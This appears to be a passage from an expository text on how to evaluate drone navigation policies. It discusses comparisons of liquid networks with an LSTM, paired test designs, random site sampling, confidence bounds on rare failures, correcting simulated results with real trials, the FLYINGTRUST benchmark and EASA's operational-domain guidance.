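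Elapsed time does not explain the whole difference between the networks. At 30 updates per second, the fixed interval was correct, but with old scans the liquid networks still succeeded in 17 to 19 flights and the LSTM in 11. The LSTM did worse than the standard CfC in every test with old scans except the hardest, at five updates per second with a new scan every fifth update, where both failed catastrophically. This is independent evidence that a CfC can be more robust than an LSTM, but Huang and colleagues do not report retrained copies, so the result could again depend partly on the particular networks trained.

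Irregular updates probably don't explain the gap on MIT's patio. If they had been the LSTM's main problem, they should also have hurt its performance in the woods, where it succeeded in 33 and 37 of 40 flights.

Huang and colleagues also flew LNN-Fly on a real drone in a forest and an indoor corridor, and all 20 corridor flights succeeded. They report no real flights with the LSTM or the standard CfC, so their comparison between architectures is based only on simulation. This comparison does not provide the outside confirmation of the MIT scenery results that Lomuscio asked for.

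In another comparison, the team removed the extra forgetting term from LNN-Fly. Without it, the drone remained nearly as safe during training but flew much more slowly, which links the term to flight speed. The MIT experiment has no comparable test of the liquid time constant.

### Paired scenes and a control for speed

The experiment by Azad, Huang and Li (2026) in *ClearNav* shows how to check whether a change to a policy caused an improvement, although it did not study liquid networks. They added three terms to the training objective for a drone with a depth camera, to penalise flying fast near obstacles, flying sideways and pointing the camera away from the direction of travel. The new policy and the baseline both used a conventional gated recurrent network.

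The team built 18 simulated scenarios not used in training and flew each policy 128 times in each. The flights were paired, with the same starting point, goal and obstacles for both policies, so neither could win by getting easier scenes. The new policy had a higher average success rate, 97.1 percent compared with 90.3, and did better in 17 scenarios and equally well in the other. The statistical test treated each scenario as one observation, which avoids counting 128 similar flights as independent evidence.

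Even with the pairing, other differences between the policies could explain the result. The new policy had also trained with a wider range of speeds, and it flew about 50 percent faster in the tests. To check whether this mattered, the team compared the baseline with a version that added only the penalty for speed near obstacles, and gave both the same commanded speeds. Over 512 paired flights in four scenarios, the penalty raised success from 90.6 to 97.2 percent and cut collisions from 8.4 to 2.6 percent. The version with the penalty still flew faster than the baseline, at 2.73 metres per second compared with 2.04, so slower flight can't explain why it collided less often.

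Azad and colleagues state that this control covers only one of the changes, the penalty for speed near obstacles. They also tested a policy from another simulator, which succeeded in 61.8 percent of flights, but did not treat this as a comparison between policies because the two simulators differed in images, physics and scoring rules. They do not report repeated training runs, so their study does not show how much retrained copies would differ.

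A team cannot repeat a gust of wind outdoors for two networks, but it can fly them one after the other from the same starting point and compare them within each pair of flights. To test whether architecture explains the MIT results, the team could pair a newly trained CfC with a newly trained LSTM of about the same size, both with access to the elapsed time.

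## From the tested places to places not tested

In the MIT flights, the CfC reached the chair 36 times out of 40 on one lawn. To claim that it works in cities, or in winter, is to draw a conclusion about places and days on which nobody has flown it. That inference needs three premises:

1. The team has defined the population, which is the full set of places and conditions that the claim covers.
2. The tested places and conditions represent that population.
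3. Nothing important has changed since the tests, either in the drone and its policy or in the places where it flies.

The MIT News article on the 2023 experiment mentions search and rescue, delivery and wildlife monitoring as possible uses. In it, Ramin Hasani, one of the researchers, calls the test scenarios "controlled and straightforward" and says that drones like these must be tested on harder challenges before they can be deployed safely.

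### Defining the population

A policy's success rate in "cities" depends on which places the word covers and how often the drone flies in each. "Cities" could mean every built-up place in the world or the 20 parks where one operator has permission to fly. If a policy succeeds in 90 percent of flights in parks and 50 percent in courtyards, its average is 86 percent for an operator that makes nine out of ten flights in parks, but 70 percent for one that divides its flights equally between the two.

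To support a claim about winter, tests need to sample different days as well as different places. Ten flights on one January afternoon cover only one winter day, which may have had fresh snow and sunshine even if most of that winter had brown grass and cloud.

### How much ten sites show

Suppose a team draws ten sites at random from a city, and the policy passes a fixed test at all of them. The calculation for a run of flights without a failure also works for sites, and gives an upper limit for q, the share of the city's sites where the policy would fail:

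q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If the policy passes at ten randomly chosen sites in a city, it could still fail at up to 26 percent of the city's sites, at 95 percent confidence. Bringing that limit below 10 percent takes 29 sites without a failure. The MIT experiment had only two urban sites, so the limit would be 78 percent even if the team had chosen them at random and the policy had passed at both.

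The limit is lower for a small population. If an operator flies in only 20 parks and the policy passes in ten of them, chosen at random, then it would fail in at most three of the 20, at 95 percent confidence. If it failed in four, the chance that the ten tested parks included none of them would be only 4 percent. The operator could also test all 20, leaving weather as the main thing still to sample.

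More flights at one site do not replace more sites. The formula for retrained copies of a network also applies to sites. The table assumes that a policy's success rate averages 70 percent across all sites, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between sites.

| Sites | Flights per site | Total flights | Typical error of the estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 21 points |
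| 1 | 400 | 400 | 20 points |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 9 points |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 7 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7 points |

Ten times as many flights at a single site reduce the error by about one point. Forty flights, one at each of 40 sites, are nearly as informative about the average as 400 flights at ten sites. But one flight per site cannot show which sites are difficult, and travel may cost more than flying, so a few flights at each of many sites are often a reasonable compromise.

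### Sites chosen for convenience or safety

These calculations require the test places to be chosen at random, but teams tend to fly near their laboratory, where they have permission and a crash would hurt nobody. Such places are often open and quiet, which may make them easier for the policy.

In a hypothetical city, 60 percent of sites are open parks, where a policy succeeds in 90 percent of flights. The rest are narrow spaces between glass buildings, where it succeeds in 40 percent. The average over all sites is 70 percent, but a team that flies only in parks will measure about 90. Testing in more parks will narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate will stay near 90.

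To choose sites at random, the team could list every eligible site from a map and draw from the list by computer. It should also record the sites it had to drop. If landowners refuse permission mainly at sites with many people, the results apply to quieter places than those on the original list.

The team can also divide the list into types, draw some sites from each and weight the results by how common each type is. If it measured 90 percent in eight parks and 40 percent in two narrow spaces between buildings, the simple average over sites would be 80 percent. Weighting by the shares in the city, 60 percent parks and 40 percent narrow spaces, gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40, or 70 percent. The team can't make this correction if it never flew between buildings.

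Choosing difficult test sites helps find failures before customers do. But the success rate at those sites will probably be lower than the rate across the city, just as the rate in parks is higher.

### Changes after the test

Even a good sample shows only how the policy and the places were when tested. A software update, a new camera or further training can change how the drone flies. The places can change too, for example if builders put up a glass façade beside a park or a café puts red chairs on the lawn.

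The average success rate can also change when the policy and the sites stay the same. If a policy succeeds in 95 percent of flights by day and 60 percent at dusk, the average in tests with one flight in ten at dusk will be about 91.5 percent. If the operator later makes half of its flights at dusk, the average will fall to 77.5 percent. An operator that records the conditions of every flight can notice the change and recalculate the expected rate.

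### Shifts that occur together

A policy that passes separate tests in snow, at dusk and with a distractor may still fail when all three occur together. In a simple invented model, the policy finds the chair as long as the chair stands out from the rest of the picture by more than zero points, and in normal conditions it stands out by ten. Snow lowers this by four points because the camera darkens the picture, dusk lowers it by five, and a red bucket nearby lowers it by four. Any one change leaves at least five points and any two leave at least one, but all three leave minus three, so the policy fails.

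In this model, the effects of the shifts on the chair's visibility add up. But shifts can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95 percent of flights in normal conditions, 90 percent in snow and 85 percent at dusk. If the losses added up, it would succeed in 80 percent of flights in snow at dusk. A measured rate of 50 percent would mean an interaction of minus 30 percentage points. An interaction can also help. For example, snow reflects the light that remains at dusk, which might make the chair easier to see.

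Measuring an interaction takes many flights because the estimate combines the errors of four success rates. With 40 flights in each of the four conditions and success rates near 70 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. To estimate an interaction as precisely as the average effect of one shift, a team needs four times as many flights.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five factors with three levels each give 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Testing each one ten times would take 2,430 flights, or 81 hours at two minutes per flight.

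A covering design requires far fewer by making sure only that every pair of levels occurs together at least once. There are 90 such pairs, and each condition includes ten of them, because five factors form ten pairs. This design covers all 90 in 11 conditions:

| Condition | Terrain | Season | Light | Distractor | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wood | Summer | Sun | None | 10 m |
| 2 | Wood | Autumn | Overcast | Blue bucket | 30 m |
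| 3 | Patio | Summer | Overcast | Blue bucket | 20 m |
| 4 | Lawn | Winter | Sun | Blue bucket | 20 m |
| 5 | Lawn | Autumn | Dusk | None | 20 m |
| 6 | Lawn | Autumn | Overcast | Red chair | 10 m |
| 7 | Wood | Winter | Dusk | Red chair | 20 m |
| 8 | Lawn | Summer | Dusk | Red chair | 30 m |
| 9 | Patio | Autumn | Sun | Red chair | 30 m |
| 10 | Patio | Winter | Overcast | None | 30 m |
| 11 | Patio | Winter | Dusk | Blue bucket | 10 m |

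With ten flights per condition, the team would make 110 flights instead of 2,430. It could also sample more sites without adding flights by using a different lawn for each of the four lawn conditions.

The design is good for finding failures but not for explaining them. If the policy fails in condition 8, the cause could be the dusk, the red chair, the distance or some combination, and the team would need more flights to find out. The design also includes only 110 of the 270 possible combinations of three levels, so a failure that needs three particular levels can go unnoticed. For example, condition 7 combines winter, dusk and a red chair, but no condition tests a lawn in winter at dusk.

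### Failures rarer than one in a thousand

Some failures, such as flying into a person, matter even if they are very rare. To show at 95 percent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one flight in 1,000, a team needs 2,995 flights without a failure, or about 100 hours of flying at two minutes per flight. If one flight fails, the team needs about 4,740 flights in total.

A good policy can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent.

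All these flights must take place in representative conditions, and their results must be independent. Suppose a policy fails in 10 percent of flights at dusk in wet weather and never otherwise, and that 2 percent of an operator's flights are in those conditions. The overall failure rate is two in 1,000, twice the limit. A representative sample of 2,995 flights would include about 60 in those conditions, of which about six would fail. A team that never tests at dusk in wet weather could fly 30,000 times without seeing a failure.

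The team could instead concentrate its flights on wet evenings. If the policy never fails at other times, its failure rate on wet evenings only has to be below 5 percent, since 0.02 × 0.05 is 0.001. Showing that takes 59 flights without a failure. But 59 flights are enough only if the assumption about the other 98 percent of flights holds, and proving that by flying would again take thousands.

### Adding simulated trials to real ones

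Simulated flights are cheap, but a simulator may be wrong about how often a policy succeeds. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a way to use a small number of real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. They tested it on a robot arm, but the method could also apply to drones:

1. The team draws a large number of situations at random from the population and builds a simulated version of each.
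2. It runs the policy in all the simulated versions.
3. It chooses some of the situations at random and runs the policy there in reality too.
4. It calculates the average difference between the real and simulated scores in these pairs, and adds that difference to the average of all the simulated scores.

With n pairs and N further simulated trials, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ(Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σfᵢ

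where Yᵢ is the real score in situation i and fᵢ the simulated one. The first sum covers only the pairs and the second covers all the simulated trials. If a drone succeeds in 80 percent of 760 simulated situations, and in the 60 that have a real flight it succeeds in 65 percent in reality and 78 percent in simulation, the estimate is 80 − 13, or 67 percent.

Because of the correction, the simulator can be wrong on average without biasing the estimate. But simulation saves real trials only if it helps to predict where the policy does well. The variance of the differences must be smaller than the variance of the real scores:

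σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f < σ_Y², or ρ > σ_f/(2σ_Y)

Here σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. If σ_Y and σ_f are equal, ρ must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested cases on both sides of this limit. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The other was a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 pairs, with scores from 0 to 1 and partial credit for picking up the object.

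| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The last row excludes the most difficult starting position. Without it, the general policy's average scores were close, at 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation. But the simulator did not predict which of the few attempts would go badly, and using it made the estimate no more precise. A drone team should therefore check how well real and simulated results agree site by site, not just whether their averages match.

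Noise in the individual trials also weakens the agreement. To reduce this noise, the team ran 20 simulated trials for each real starting position, each from a slightly different position, and averaged the scores.

More simulation helps only up to a point, because the correction still depends on the 60 real trials. When the team reused objects to reach 50,000 simulated trials for the general policy, the main version of the method barely improved after 5,000.

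The guarantee also requires that the paired and additional situations come from the same population. In the experiments, the additional simulated objects came from another collection, which the team had filtered for similar objects. In the test with four starting positions, the general policy scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. The method would therefore estimate a real score of about 0.78, below the real trials' average of 0.825. The lower simulated score on the additional objects could be due to chance or to the second collection being harder.

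To support a claim about cities, the pairs would have to include real flights at randomly chosen city sites. A correction measured in the woods may be wrong in cities, and we couldn't detect that from simulated city flights alone, however many we ran.

### What FLYINGTRUST varies and leaves out

In FLYINGTRUST, a simulated benchmark by Li and colleagues, results can depend strongly on the combination of aircraft, place and navigation program. Half of its 36 quadrotor types use data from real aircraft and half are virtual. They differ in thrust relative to weight and in how fast they can start to rotate. The seven scenes include a forest, a city, a maze and walls with gaps 85 to 90 centimetres wide. Each program has ten trials in each of the 252 combinations of aircraft and scene, except that the only learned program has no results for one scene. A trial succeeds if the drone reaches the goal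 within 90 seconds and stays within 2 metres of it.

In the forest, NavRL, a published policy trained by trial and error, and Fast-Planner, a conventional path planner, both succeeded in more than 80 percent of trials. In another scene, where the drone had to drop quickly to pass under obstacles, Fast-Planner succeeded in 38 percent of trials and NavRL in less than 5 percent. Li and colleagues observed that NavRL avoided obstacles only by turning right and never by changing height, probably because its training data lacked other examples. Forest trials alone would not have revealed this limitation.

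The aircraft mattered too. EGO-Planner, another conventional planner, had the highest average on powerful virtual drones, but on the weakest real types it did about as well as flying straight ahead without avoiding anything. NavRL's success rate hardly changed with the aircraft. The best program therefore depends on the drone, and tests on a single aircraft cannot show this.

Li and colleagues also combine the results into one score per program, giving each of the three common scenes a weight of 1.2 and each of the four extreme ones a weight of 1. For a program tested in all seven scenes, the extreme ones account for 53 percent of the total weight. That mix may expose weaknesses well, but an operator who flies only over forests would need different weights and might choose a different program.

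FLYINGTRUST does not include changes in lighting, moving obstacles, sensor noise, delays or worn hardware, and it keeps the flight controller's settings fixed. Li and colleagues name all of these as future extensions. As it stands, the benchmark cannot show how a policy would cope with dusk or snow. Li and colleagues present it as a way to decide which combinations deserve real flights, not as a replacement for those flights.

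### Declared conditions of use

Aviation regulators address the same problem by asking developers to declare where a system is meant to work. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says developers should provide evidence that a learned system performs safely "within its declared operational domain".

In EASA's guidance, the operational domain covers the conditions of use for the whole system, such as a drone with its sensors, software and operator, while the operational design domain covers the conditions for the learned component, such as the policy that steers the drone. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on how to define the two domains and translate one into the other.

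Developers of self-driving cars usually define an operational design domain through scenarios. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, propose defining it through the parameters of the data instead. For the chair policy, an invented declaration might read:

- The light beside the chair is between 2,000 and 50,000 lux.
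- The wind is no stronger than 5 metres per second.
- The drone starts between 5 and 15 metres from the chair.
- No other red object is within 10 metres of the chair.

An operator can check the first three conditions with instruments before take-off, but someone has to look for red objects. Declaring a range does not show that the policy works throughout it. The ends of the three ranges combine in eight ways, such as the weakest light with the strongest wind and the longest distance. The declaration permits flights in all eight combinations, even if the team has flown in none of them.

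EASA suggests questions for authorities to ask developers, and several correspond to the premises of the inference from tested to untested places. To define the population, authorities would ask about the limits of the operational domain and what the system should not be used for. To assess the sample, they would ask whether the datasets are representative and whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA also suggests asking how the operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment.

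Much of this framework is still a proposal. EASA published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as a Notice of Proposed Amendment in November 2025. According to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), it was the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI and had a three-month consultation. The agency's terms of reference for the rulemaking list manufacturers and operators of unmanned aircraft among those affected.

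EASA's separate AI Concept Paper contains technical guidance. Its second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and advanced automation with little or no real-time human intervention. A drone that flew to a target without supervision would probably count as advanced automation.

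### How PILOT limits its own claims

The 2026 study *PILOT* tested a simulation-trained policy that flew through a wood. In simulation, the policy succeeded in all 100 trials in two scenes with upright cylinders, 96 in a denser scene and 83 where it had to pass through narrow gates. The paper is unusually explicit that these results describe performance in the conditions tested and do not guarantee safe flight.

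It also gives a technical reason for this caution. Training penalized the policy for planning a path that came too close to an obstacle or demanded too much acceleration. The penalty discourages such plans but does not rule them out, particularly when the camera's images are unlike those in training or its measurements are noisy.

The real flights took place at one indoor and two outdoor sites. Indoors, the drone flew between boxes and through doorways in a 5-by-9-metre space to a goal 6.5 metres away. The paper says the flight does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary real-world uncertainty. It leaves moving obstacles and external disturbances to future work.

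The abstract goes further and says that the indoor and outdoor flights confirm the planner's "cross-domain generalization". According to the paper, the drone completed the reported trials without a collision, but the paper does not state how many real flights the team made. Without that number, readers cannot calculate a success rate for any of the three sites, let alone estimate one for other woods.
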